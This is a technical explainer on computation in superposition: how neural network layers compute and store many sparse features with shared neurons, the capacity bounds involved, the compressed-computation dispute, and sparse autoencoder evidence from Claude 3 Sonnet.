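| Active features | $n_1, n_2, n_3, n_4$ | AB | AC | AD | BC | BD | CD |
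|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or any one | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B, C, D | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When A and B are active, the readout for AB is 1 and the readout for every other pair is at most 0.5. By symmetry, the same pattern holds for any other two features. A threshold of 0.75 therefore gives the correct value for all six ANDs, as long as no more than two features are active.

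The readout fails when A, B and C are all active. The pairs AD, BD and CD are absent, but all three read 1. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because a reading of 1 means a pair is present when two features are active but absent when three are.

Choosing different weights can't eliminate the error seen in the readings of 0.5. The neuron activations for the pairs AB and CD are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which add up to (1, 1, 1, 1), and so do the activations for AC and BD. Any weighted sum of the neurons therefore gives AB and CD the same total reading as AC and BD. A perfect detector for AB would need totals of 1 and 0, so the errors in the four readings must add up to at least 1, and the largest must be at least ¼. Averaging AB's two neurons and subtracting ¼ reaches this minimum, giving 0.75 for AB and at most 0.25 for every other pair. Removing the remaining error takes another nonlinearity,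 such as a neuron in a later layer that applies the threshold.

The scheme fails when exactly three features are active, so its failure rate depends on sparsity. If each feature is independently active on 1% of inputs, about 0.7% of inputs with at least two active features have exactly three. If each feature is active on 30% of inputs, the figure is about 22%.

All four neurons here are polysemantic, and no AND has its own neuron. But the layer can be described simply in terms of six features, each of which uses two neurons.

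### Random subsets of features

This layer is a small version of a construction in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024), which computes the AND of every pair of $m$ binary features when at most $s$ are active. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features instead of one chosen by hand. Each feature is included with probability $p$ and read with weight 1. Every neuron has a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two features in its subset are active. To read the AND of features $k$ and $l$, we average the outputs of all the neurons that read both.

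For a neuron that reads both, the input to the ReLU splits into the answer and the interference:

$$\underbrace{x_k + x_l - 1}_{\text{1 only if both are active}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j} x_j}_{\text{other features in its subset}}.$$

The interference is never negative, so any error makes the reading too high, as in the four-neuron example.

The error in the reading depends on how many of the pair's two features are active. If both are active, the neuron outputs 1 plus the number of other active features in its subset. If one is active, it outputs only the number of other active features. If neither is active, it outputs zero unless at least two other features in its subset are active. Each other active feature is in the subset with probability $p$, which gives the following averages.

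| State of the pair | Average reading | With $p$ = 5% and five active features |
|---|---|---|
| Both active | $1 + p(s-2)$ | 1.15 |
| One active | $p(s-1)$ | 0.20 |
| Neither active | about $p^2 s(s-1)/2$ | 0.02 |

The limit on accuracy comes from pairs with one active feature. In the proof by Hänni and colleagues, these pairs also have the largest error among the absent pairs.

Averaging helps because all the neurons in the group carry the same answer but different interference. Their subsets all contain $k$ and $l$ but are otherwise independent. In the four-neuron example, each group had only two neurons and each subset held three quarters of the features, so one extra active feature was enough to make the answer wrong.

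A smaller $p$ causes less interference but leaves fewer neurons to average over, since a layer of $n$ neurons has about $np^2$ for each pair of features. In a layer with 3,072 neurons and $p$ = 5%, a neuron reads about 50 out of 1,000 features and a typical pair shares about eight neurons. By chance, around 230 of the 499,500 pairs would share no neurons and be unreadable. Hänni and colleagues set $p = \log^2 m/\sqrt{n}$, which makes every pair's group of shared neurons large enough with overwhelming probability as the layer grows. For 1,000 features and 3,072 neurons, this formula gives 86%, which is not sparse. Their construction needs surprisingly few neurons in the limit, but that result describes layers much wider than GPT-2's.

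Hänni and colleagues also count a feature as computed only if some fixed weighted sum of the neurons, plus a constant, is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the correct 0 or 1 on every allowed input. Probing studies often test only whether a plane separates the inputs where the feature is 1 from those where it is 0. That isn't enough for further computation, because the inputs may come arbitrarily close to the plane. Hänni and colleagues give an example of two features that can each be separated by a plane, but whose AND no MLP layer can make separable.

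ANDs can be combined to express other Boolean functions. For binary features, "A or B" equals A + B − AB, and "exactly one of A and B" equals A + B − 2AB, where AB is the AND, so a later layer can read either with a weighted sum. ANDs of three or more features work the same way with a lower bias, such as −2 for three features. Weighted sums that include these ANDs can express any Boolean function of a few features.

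This proof shows that suitable weights exist. Shi and colleagues note that it relies on someone who knows the weights to choose the readouts, and that it doesn't guarantee that a probe trained on limited data would find those readouts.

Something similar can come out of training, though for a different task. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 features. Each feature ended up with five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features. When they moved one feature's activations onto the neurons of another feature with equally many, the strongest output always switched to the other feature. So the choice of neurons identifies the feature, as in the random-subset layer. (An earlier version of this network is the subject of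 a dispute, since Bhagat and colleagues, in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced its apparent success to an unintended mixing of the inputs.)

### Every neuron for every AND

Sparse connections aren't essential. Consider four neurons that read two features with weights of +1 or −1 and have no bias. Add the outputs of the two neurons whose weights have equal signs, and subtract the outputs of the two whose signs differ:

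$$\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) + \text{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2) - \text{ReLU}(-x_1+x_2).$$

This equals $|x_1+x_2| - |x_1-x_2|$, which is 2 when both features are active and 0 otherwise. Half of it is the AND.

In a wide layer with random weights, each pair of features divides the neurons into these sign groups differently. Hänni and colleagues prove that a linear readout can therefore recover the AND of every pair from a sufficiently wide random layer, without any training of that layer. The readout gives positive weights to neurons where the signs agree and negative weights to those where they differ. Other active features add noise to each neuron, but averaging over the whole layer reduces it. A linear probe may therefore find an AND that did not come from training and that the model never uses.

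Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, found a dense circuit of this sort in trained networks. The networks had 100 inputs and 1,000 hidden neurons, and were trained to output the AND of every pair of inputs. Typically three inputs were active at once. Each neuron read every input with one of two weights, such as 0.1 and −0.25, so the neurons fall into four groups according to the weights they give to any two inputs. If the bias is 0.05 and no other inputs are active, the outputs of the four groups are as follows.

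| Inputs | Both weights 0.1 | 0.1 and −0.25 | −0.25 and 0.1 | Both weights −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the outer two columns, subtracting the inner two and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND. If the ReLU never set negative values to zero, the weights would cancel and this combination would always be zero, so the whole signal comes from the zeros in the table.

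Newgas argues that this circuit can be more accurate than random subsets when few inputs are active. Each neuron is noisier because it receives every input, but each AND is averaged over the full layer instead of a small group of neurons. Newgas acknowledges that the argument relies on approximations. If language models compute this way, looking for the handful of neurons behind a feature would be futile.

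### When the inputs are in superposition too

So far every neuron could read its inputs cleanly. In a transformer, the features arrive in the residual stream with overlapping directions. A neuron with the subset {A, B, C} has to read along the sum of three directions, so the input to its ReLU is

$$(d_A + d_B + d_C)\cdot h - 1 = A + B + C - 1 + \text{interference}.$$

To handle superposed inputs, Hänni and colleagues keep the random subsets and replace each feature in a subset with its direction. The layer then computes nearly what it did before, as long as the interference is small.

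Interference may be a problem when a neuron reads a large subset of features, because every active feature interferes with every direction that the neuron adds up. If a neuron reads 50 features from a 768-dimensional stream and five features are active, random overlaps cause a typical error of $\sqrt{5 \times 50/768}$, or about 0.57, which is large for a neuron that has to distinguish one active feature from two.

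This error also arises before the ReLU, which biases the neuron's average output. Suppose one feature in the subset is active, so the neuron's input should be 0. Errors of ±0.57 average out to zero, but the ReLU keeps the positive ones and sets the negative ones to zero, so the average output is about 0.23. A neuron whose input should be 1 still outputs about 1.01 on average. The gap between one and two active features therefore shrinks from 1 to 0.78, and averaging over more neurons won't restore it. This is why the construction needs a considerably wider layer when its inputs are in superposition.

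*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies compressed inputs in isolation by giving every AND its own output unit, so no neurons are shared and all the interference comes from the input. Each unit adds the readings of its two features. Without interference the sum is 0, 1 or 2, so a threshold of 1.5 detects when both features are active.

If 20 of 1,000 features are active in 768 dimensions, the typical interference in this sum is about 0.23. Li and colleagues' formula then implies that a pair with one active feature crosses the threshold about 1.5% of the time. There are 19,600 such pairs and only 190 with two active features, so the layer produces roughly 300 false ANDs alongside the 190 real ones. Raising the threshold to 1.7 cuts the false ones to about 25 but misses about 20 real ones. The best threshold is therefore above the midpoint between the clean scores, closer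 to 2, because pairs with one active feature far outnumber pairs with two.

The errors also come in clusters. If an inactive feature happens to get a high reading, its pairs with the 20 active features all get high sums. An input is therefore more likely to have no errors than if the same average number of errors occurred independently.

Any interference that remains in the output becomes input interference for the next layer, and over many layers it can grow out of control. The remedy is to round. For example,

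$$2\,\text{ReLU}(r - 0.5) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(r - 1)$$

turns every reading $r$ up to 0.5 into 0 and every reading from 1 upwards into 1, which would clean up the four-neuron example completely as long as no more than two features are active. But it takes two neurons per feature, more than the sharing saved. In the deep networks of Hänni and colleagues, layers that compute a chosen list of ANDs alternate with error-correction layers, and the correction itself runs in superposition, with fewer neurons than features. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) contrasts this with a construction by Micah Adler and Nir Shavit, which applies a threshold after every stage.

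It is unclear whether language models do any error correction like this. Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel found that GPT-2 small's outputs barely change when its activations change slightly, as they would if later layers rounded off small errors. Hänni and colleagues count this as weak evidence that language models do correct errors.

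## How many features each kind can hold, and whether training gets there

The number of features a layer can hold depends mostly on how many are active at once and on what counts as reading a feature. In the bounds below, $n$ is the width of the layer, $N$ is the number of features it stores, $k$ is the largest number active at once, and $M$ is the number of new features it computes. $O(\cdot)$ marks an upper bound and $\Omega(\cdot)$ a lower bound, both up to a constant factor.

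### Storage and the cost of reading

Storage is limited by how features are read out, because a neuron in the next layer has to extract its feature with little more than a dot product. The residual stream has ample room for the raw information. Recording which 20 of 50,000 features are active takes about 251 bits, and the 768 numbers in GPT-2 small's residual stream hold 12,288 bits even at 16 bits each.

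Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how wide a layer must be for this. They give each feature a storage direction and a fixed reading direction. Every reading must come within $\varepsilon$ of the true value, for every combination of at most $k$ active features with values between −1 and 1. The smallest width that works lies between

$$\Omega_\varepsilon\Big(\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{N}{k}\Big) \quad\text{and}\quad O\Big(\frac{k^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log N\Big),$$

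where the lower bound assumes that $N$ is large compared with $k^3$. For a fixed $k$ and $\varepsilon$, the width only has to grow with the logarithm of $N$, so the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. Active features are what cost a lot, since doubling $k$ roughly quadruples the width.

The upper bound on the number of dimensions needed comes from using random directions. If every overlap is smaller than $\varepsilon/k$, then $k$ active features can't cause an error larger than $\varepsilon$, even if all their contributions have the same sign. With 50,000 features, 20 of them active, and a tolerance of ½, which is just enough to tell 0 from 1, the overlaps have to stay below 0.025. The proof's formula gives about 84,000 dimensions for random directions to meet that limit with 99% probability.

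The lower bound rules out a much better arrangement. The overlaps between every reading direction and every storage direction form an $N \times N$ matrix of rank at most $n$. By a theorem of Noga Alon's, a low-rank matrix with ones on its diagonal can't be close to zero everywhere else. Garg and colleagues apply this to every large enough subset of the features, so each subset contains a pair that interferes. Turán's theorem, from graph theory, then implies that some feature has at least $2k$ others that each disturb its reading by more than $\varepsilon/k$. At least $k$ of those disturbances have the same sign, so an input with only $k$ of these same-sign features active pushes the error past $\varepsilon$.

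Adding a bias and a ReLU to the reader doesn't lower this bound when the features are binary and the task is to tell which are active. A ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so it can't separate cases that the dot product has mixed up. (In the antipodal pair, the ReLU did remove errors in a feature's strength, but when only one feature was active, a threshold on the raw reading could already identify it.) The bound doesn't apply to a sparse-optimisation decoder, which recovers every combination exactly from $O(k\log(N/k))$ dimensions. This is linear in $k$ instead of nearly quadratic.

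### Every combination or a typical one

The requirement of 84,000 dimensions is for a guarantee that covers every combination of active features, including the rare ones whose overlaps all have the same sign. The earlier estimate, that 20 active features cause an error of only 0.16 in 768 dimensions, is for a typical combination. Random overlaps have a size of about $1/\sqrt n$. If $k$ of them all have the same sign, they add up to about $k/\sqrt n$, and keeping this below a fixed tolerance requires $n$ to grow with $k^2$. The typical error, by the earlier formula, is only about $\sqrt{k/n}$, so $n$ needs to grow only with $k$ to keep it small.

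Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, makes the typical case precise. If the directions are random and don't depend on which features are active, then without other noise a width of

$$n \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

keeps every reading within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. With the same numbers as before and a 1% chance of failure, this comes to about 2,600 dimensions instead of 84,000. Storing 100,000 features instead of 50,000 would add only about 110. By the same formula, GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions are enough for five active features out of 50,000.

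That last figure is a conservative guarantee, not an estimate of what GPT-2 does. Vompa also ran 40,000 simulated trials in each of many settings, and a more exact Gaussian approximation matched the observed failure rates well when failures were rare. The bigger gap is between random and trained directions. Interference between related words, as in the experiment by Prieto and colleagues, can add up instead of cancelling, and neither bound describes that well.

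Training has little room to reduce interference on average. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* considers any set of linear readers that each read their own feature at full strength, and shows that their mean squared interference is at least

$$\frac{N-n}{n\,(N-1)}.$$

For 50,000 features in 768 dimensions, the lowest possible root-mean-square cosine similarity between pairs of feature directions is 0.0358. Random directions already achieve 0.0361, so training can barely lower it, but training can still change which features interfere with each other.

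The overlaps between storage directions also don't determine how much a layer can hold. Suppose we add $3p$ to every storage direction and $3q$ to every reading direction, where $p$ and $q$ are unit vectors orthogonal to each other and to all the original directions. Every reading stays the same. But if the original directions were nearly orthogonal, the storage directions now have a cosine of about 0.9 with each other, and each feature's reading direction has a cosine of only 0.1 with its own storage direction. Garg and colleagues use a construction like this to show that only overlaps between one feature's reading direction and another's storage direction have to be small. They also show that such arrangements cannot occur if all the vectors have lengths close to 1.

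### Counting parameters

Random directions store features well no matter what the features mean, but the weights of a layer that computes have to specify which inputs go into which output.

Adler and Shavit (2024) turn this into a bound in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. Their main example is a family of tasks in which a network receives $N$ binary features and must output $M$ pairwise ANDs in a given order. One architecture must be able to perform every task in the family, with only its parameters changing between tasks.

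Four features have six pairs, so there are 6 × 5 = 30 ordered lists of two ANDs. Two networks with the same architecture and the same parameters compute the same function, so 30 tasks need 30 different parameter settings, and hence at least five bits. In general the parameters need at least $\log_2$ of the number of tasks, which for ordered lists of ANDs is $\Omega(M \log M)$ bits. A network with a fixed number of $n \times n$ weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight only has room for a multiple of $n^2$ bits. Therefore

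$$n = \Omega\big(\sqrt{M\log M}\big), \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad M = O\Big(\frac{n^2}{\log n}\Big).$$

We can do the same count for a real layer. The two weight matrices of an MLP in GPT-2 small contain about 4.7 million weights, or 75 million bits at 16 bits each. Specifying one pair of features out of 50,000 takes about 30 bits. The layer therefore can't compute every possible list of more than about 2.5 million ANDs, which is around 800 per neuron. This is an upper limit, and a trained layer may compute far fewer.

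The bound makes no assumption about the activation function, and it holds even for inputs with just two active features. Adler and Shavit get the same bound for permutations, where the network only reorders its input features, so the bound doesn't depend on the task being nonlinear. A permutation creates no new features, but the weights still have to encode where each one goes.

The limit also applies to networks that make mistakes, as long as they are right on some fixed fraction of inputs above one half. Shi and colleagues caution that this fraction covers only inputs that switch on one of the listed pairs. If the list is short and we count all pairs of active features instead, a network that always outputs 0 is nearly always right.

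Ignoring constant factors, storing a million features takes a width of about 20 (the base-2 logarithm of a million) when only a few are active, while being able to compute any ordered list of a million ANDs takes about 4,500 neurons. Using one neuron per AND would take a million.

### A construction that nearly reaches the bound

Adler and Shavit also build networks with $O(\sqrt M \log M)$ neurons that compute any such list without errors, a count within a factor of $\sqrt{\log M}$ of the lower bound. Both inputs and outputs are in superposition. Each feature has a random set of coordinates, and the network recovers the feature's value by averaging over that set.

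Each AND then gets its own random set of neurons. The network sends both of the AND's inputs to those neurons, which have a bias of −1 and so become active when both inputs are present. Averaging over the set gives the answer plus some interference from other ANDs whose sets overlap. The network then compresses the results again, and a threshold removes the remaining interference, so many such blocks can be chained without errors building up. The network never carries out the wide intermediate steps, because Adler and Shavit multiply the matrices together in advance.

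In the random-subset layer of Hänni and colleagues, each input feature has a set of neurons, and the AND of two features has to be read from the neurons their sets share. This works well when a feature takes part in many ANDs, but giving each AND its own set works better when a feature takes part in at most $M^{1/4}$ of them. The full construction uses both methods, plus extra machinery for ANDs that combine a frequently used feature with a rarely used one.

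The bounds nearly match when at most two features are active. But for $k$ active features, the construction's width grows by a factor of about $k\,2^k \log N$. At $k = 20$, $k\,2^k$ alone is about 21 million. So the proof doesn't establish how close a network can get to the lower bound with as many active features as seem plausible for language models.

### Why computing every AND can be cheaper

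Hänni and colleagues appear to beat this lower bound. When the inputs are in superposition, their layer makes all pairwise ANDs of $N$ features readable with a width of about $\sqrt N$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Since the number of pairs $M$ is about $N^2/2$, the width is roughly $M^{1/4}$, far below $\sqrt{M \log M}$. When the inputs are not in superposition, the width is only $O(\log^8 N)$.

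This doesn't contradict the counting bound, because "compute all the pairs" is a single task. Specifying the only member of a family takes $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits, so the counting argument gives no useful bound. The weights can be random because they don't need to encode which pairs matter. Someone makes that choice later by picking a readout for a particular pair, and Hänni and colleagues don't count the readouts as part of the layer. If a transformer layer had to write a chosen list of ANDs along chosen directions in the residual stream, its output weights would have to encode that list, and the counting bound would apply again.

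The small widths also apply only when $N$ is very large. As Shi and colleagues point out, $\log_2^8 N$ is already about 25 billion for a million features. Hänni and colleagues sketch a proof of a further bound, shown in the last row of this table, for deep networks with error-correction layers in between.

| Task | Width, without constants | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Store $N$ features, sparse-optimisation decoder | $k\log(N/k)$ | Every combination, exact recovery |
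| Store $N$ features, linear readers | between $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac Nk$ and $k^2\log N$ | Every combination, fixed error |
| Store $N$ features, linear readers | $k\log N$ is enough | Typical combination, random directions, fixed error |
| Any ordered list of $M$ ANDs | between $\sqrt{M\log M}$ and $\sqrt M\log M$ | Fixed depth and precision, at most two active |
| All pairwise ANDs of $N$ clean features | $\log^8 N$ is enough | One fixed task, fixed $k$ and error, free choice of readouts |
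| All pairwise ANDs of $N$ superposed features | $\sqrt N$ is enough, up to log factors | The same, with a chosen encoding |
| Deep sparse circuit with $N$ features per layer | $N^{2/3}k^2$ is enough, up to log factors | Fails on a negligible share of inputs |

### The compressed-computation dispute

All of these constructions use weights that someone designed or drew at random. They don't show whether gradient descent finds anything similar, and the best-known attempt to find out was flawed at first.

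Dan Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons on 100 sparse inputs. For each input $x_i$, the neurons were supposed to compute $\text{ReLU}(x_i)$. If each neuron handles only one input, the network can compute 50 of these functions perfectly and ignore the rest. An ignored function has an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is active, so this naive solution has a loss of 1/12, or 0.0833, per feature. The trained network had a lower loss, which looked like computation in superposition.

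The explanation offered in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* lies in how the network handled its inputs. It stored the 100 inputs along random directions in a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions and read them back along the same directions. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions overlap by about 0.03, so reading the stream gave $x - \mathcal{M}x$ instead of $x$, where $\mathcal{M}$ is a matrix of small overlaps. The target for the whole network was $\text{ReLU}(x) + x$. To reach it, the neurons had to produce

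$$\text{ReLU}(x) + \mathcal{M}x,$$

which contains a linear mixture of the inputs that nobody had intended.

Bhagat and colleagues then varied the mixture. With $\mathcal{M} = 0$, the network no longer beat the naive loss on sparse inputs. When a network trained with the mixture continued training without it, its loss went straight back to the naive loss, so the mixture wasn't just helping the optimizer find a good solution. The advantage grew with the size of the entries of $\mathcal{M}$ up to about 0.03, then shrank. The neurons mostly read and wrote within the 50 directions that the mixture stretches most.

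This is strong evidence that the gain came from the mixture, but it's less clear how. Bhagat and colleagues built a set of weights from $\mathcal{M}$ alone, which beat the naive loss but didn't match the trained network. They describe the mechanism as only partly understood. Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single runs without error bars.

### A different loss

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the residual connection, which also removed the unintended mixture. Under squared error, their network again learned half of the functions and ignored the rest. When they trained on the fourth power of the error instead, it learned all 100 about equally well, using the shared code in which each feature has five to seven neurons. Heimersheim is also an author of both earlier papers.

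The fourth power penalises large errors more. One error of 1 adds as much loss as four errors of ½ under squared error, but as much as sixteen under the fourth power. This discourages the network from ignoring any function completely. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8 all spread the error evenly, so the exact choice didn't matter much. The naive solution's fourth-power loss was 28 times that of the trained network.

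Because features share neurons, the trained network makes every output too small. When one input is active, its output rises with a slope of 0.81 instead of 1. Some of the signal leaks through the shared neurons into the outputs of inactive features, and scaling every output down reduces this leakage.

The particular code seems to matter little. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replaced the trained weights with a hand-made assignment of five neurons to each feature, adjusted to keep overlaps small. They fitted three numbers: the weight for neurons in a feature's set, the weight for all other neurons, and the scale of the output. The loss was only 12% higher than the trained network's. So training found a good code from a large class of sparse codes, much like those in the theory.

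Squared error likely failed here because the compressed-computation network's output is a plain weighted sum of its neurons, with no ReLU to remove interference. The absolute-value networks of Elhage and colleagues, which shared neurons under squared error, had a ReLU at the output that removed much of the interference. The storage model without its ReLU also had no incentive to use superposition under squared error.

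We can't infer much about language models from the choice of exponent, because they train on the probability of the next token and not on the error of each feature. The result also covers only two functions per neuron, far from any of the theoretical limits. Larger versions, with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, also spread their errors evenly, even with the inputs in superposition, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim didn't check whether those networks use the same code.

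Small networks trained on AND formulas provide further evidence. Adler and Shavit report that they and Dan Alistarh later found that ordinary training produces the arrangement in which each AND has its own set of neurons.

### How much training adds to a random code

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* compares trained codes with random ones, using 400 small trained networks with two or four times as many features as neurons. Its main measure is a limit on the number of active features. Below the limit, a linear reader with a threshold can identify every feature, whichever others are active. A limit of 4.5, for example, means this always works with four active features, but fails for at least one feature under some combination of five. The results that follow are for networks with twice as many features as neurons.

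| Neurons | Trained on squared error | Trained on fourth power | Untrained random code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| 400 | 1.1 | 10.5 | 8.9 |

Training on squared error again gives codes that are nearly useless for this purpose, because some features get such short directions that a second active feature is enough to hide them. Training on the fourth power of the error gives codes that can handle more active features than random codes can, but only one to two more. This advantage was largest at 200 neurons and smaller at 400. The largest networks may have needed more training, since all the networks got the same number of steps.

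The random codes improve almost exactly as the square root of the width. This is about what we would expect from the nearly quadratic bound of Garg and colleagues for a guarantee that covers every combination. Most of the capacity in the table therefore comes from having many dimensions, and training adds a modest amount.

### What random layers already make readable

The same is true of computed features, which complicates probing. Hänni and colleagues read every pairwise AND from random layers. At least for a fixed number of active features, the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors, as the layer gets wider.

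Once the ANDs are readable, "exactly one of A and B" is readable too. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain Marks's puzzling 2024 finding that linear probes on language models can recover such combinations for arbitrary pairs of features. A model has no obvious use for, say, whether a text is either French or about cooking but not both, but a random enough layer would make that combination readable even if the model never used it.

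A successful probe for a computed feature is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the feature. Hänni and colleagues also apply this warning to directions that explain a large share of a feature's variance, such as 80%, and to features that sparse autoencoders find.

A fitted probe can also extract more than the network's own output layer does. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, fitted linear probes on untrained codes handled 1 to 2.6 more active features than the code's own simple readout. On codes trained with the fourth power, the network's own output usually did at least as well as the probe. Good probe performance alone therefore doesn't show whether the network's output does as well.

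Garg and colleagues point out that the next layer has only as many linear readers as neurons. That is far too few to read every pairwise AND separately, even if each one is readable. To find out whether the model relies on a particular AND, a researcher has to change it in the activations and check whether the model's predictions change.

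## Evidence for superposition in the residual stream

### More tokens than dimensions

The simplest argument, from Nanda, is that GPT-2 small has about 65 vocabulary tokens for each dimension of its residual stream. If each token is a feature, the features must be in superposition.

A model could tell all 50,257 tokens apart without superposition, using only 16 features, because 16 yes-or-no properties have 65,536 combinations. Suppose each token has its own pattern of +1s and −1s along 16 orthogonal directions, and a token's score is the dot product of its pattern with the stream. When the stream holds the correct token's pattern, that token scores 16 and every other token scores at most 14, so a softmax can pick the correct one if the scores are scaled up. The token directions overlap heavily, but the features are not in superposition because each of the 16 has its own orthogonal direction.

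Tokens share properties such as language, part of speech and capitalisation, and a model could represent many tokens partly as combinations of these, though real vocabularies surely don't divide neatly this way. The counting argument is therefore only persuasive if tokens, or their meanings, are separate features. In its favour, storing tokens in superposition would cause little interference, since only one occurs at each position.

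Sanjeev Arora and colleagues made an early case for superposed meanings in 2018. As Shi and colleagues describe it, Arora's group proved that, under a simplified model of how text is generated, an ambiguous word's embedding is roughly a sum of vectors for its senses, weighted by how common each sense is. The embedding of "bank" would then be a large vector for its financial sense plus a smaller one for its river sense. Arora's group recovered the senses with sparse coding, the older method behind sparse autoencoders. The result is mostly of historical interest for transformers because it concerns stand-alone word vectors.

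### Overlaps in the output head

The output head of a language model is a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. Each token's score is the dot product of its row with the final residual stream. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* treats tokens as features and their rows as the feature directions, in four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters.

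Every row in these models has a nonzero length, so the models don't drop tokens the way toy models drop unimportant features. Since the vocabulary is also much larger than the width, the paper concludes that the models are in strong superposition. This is the counting argument plus a check on row lengths, and the 16-property vocabulary would meet both conditions too.

The paper also found that the average squared overlap between rows is roughly one over the width, although the data were too noisy to fit a line. This is evidence against the 16-property code, which would give about 1/16 even in a 768-dimensional stream. But rows that were random mixtures of 768 orthogonal features would also give about 1/768. The measurement therefore shows that the rows spread over most of the available dimensions, but not whether the tokens themselves are the features.

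The results on loss are more informative. In the paper's toy model, strong superposition makes the loss fall roughly as one over the width, because the squared overlaps between feature vectors shrink at that rate. Without superposition, the loss comes from the features that the model drops, so it depends on how often those features occur. Token frequencies follow a power law with an exponent close to 1, and for such frequencies the toy model's loss without superposition falls only very slowly as width increases.

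To compare this with real models, the paper fitted losses on four text datasets with

$$L = \frac{C}{n^{\alpha}} + L_0,$$

where $n$ is the width and $L_0$ is a separate constant for each combination of model family and dataset. The fitted exponent $\alpha$ was 0.91 ± 0.04. Doubling the width therefore cuts the first term by about 47%, compared with 50% if the exponent were exactly 1. For DeepMind's Chinchilla models, the paper inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from a published scaling law.

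This is a good match for such a simple theory, but wider models in these families also tend to be deeper, so the fit can't isolate the effect of width. The paper acknowledges that the layers contribute a loss of their own, and that how this part falls with depth is unknown. It also cites a rival toy model in which the loss falls as one over the width because many parameters do the same noisy task and their errors average out, though it argues that this applies mainly to models with capacity to spare. Superposition predicts an exponent near 1, but other mechanisms could also produce it.

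Shi and colleagues also point out that the analysis doesn't measure intermediate layers. Those layers presumably carry many features that aren't tokens, such as "this text is French".

### Millions of latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

The main evidence about intermediate layers comes from large sparse autoencoders. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three of them on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic production model. They chose the residual stream partly because it is narrower than the MLP layer, so working with it takes less compute.

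| Latents | Dead | Alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

A latent counts as dead here if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and together they explained at least 65% of the activations' variance. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the model's width, so we can't calculate the number of latents per dimension. But even if the stream had 20,000 dimensions, the largest dictionary would have about 600 live latents per dimension.

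To test whether these latents mean anything, Templeton and colleagues picked four that were easy to interpret, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. They had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the text matched the description for about 1,000 activations of each latent. Strong activations matched very well and weak ones less so, which shows that clear latents exist. To study how common they are, the researchers compared 100 random latents with 100 random MLP neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote an explanation of each and then used it to predict further activations. Its predictions were significantly better for the latents.

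The latents weren't just copies of neurons either. In a random sample from the smallest dictionary, 82% of latents had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

They then steered the model by clamping latents, which means fixing a latent's activation at a chosen value while the model runs. When they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its usual maximum, the model identified itself as the bridge. Another latent was active on errors in code. Clamping it to three times its maximum made the model produce an error message for correct code, and clamping it to minus five times its maximum made the model predict the output that some buggy code would have given without the bug. Clamping a third latent, which was active on functions that add numbers, made the model answer 3 instead of 2 for a function that multiplies 1 by 2.

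These results are strong evidence that the directions affect the model's predictions in ways that match their descriptions. They are weaker evidence of what the model normally does with the directions, since the clamped values were well outside the usual range.

### Why latents are not a count of features

Researchers choose a dictionary's width, so the figure of 12 million doesn't measure how many features the model has. The smallest of the three dictionaries has one latent for San Francisco, the middle one has two and the largest has eleven. Templeton and colleagues have no estimate of the total number of features, but they think they are quite likely orders of magnitude short of finding them all.

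The number of concepts found depends fairly regularly on dictionary size. A concept had an even chance of getting its own latent when its frequency in the training data was slightly below one over the number of live latents. If this trend continues, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live latents to have that chance.

Missing latents are ambiguous too. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. The dictionary may lack latents for some of the model's features, or the model may represent some boroughs as combinations of other features. Templeton and colleagues give the example of "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", which together would specify New York City.

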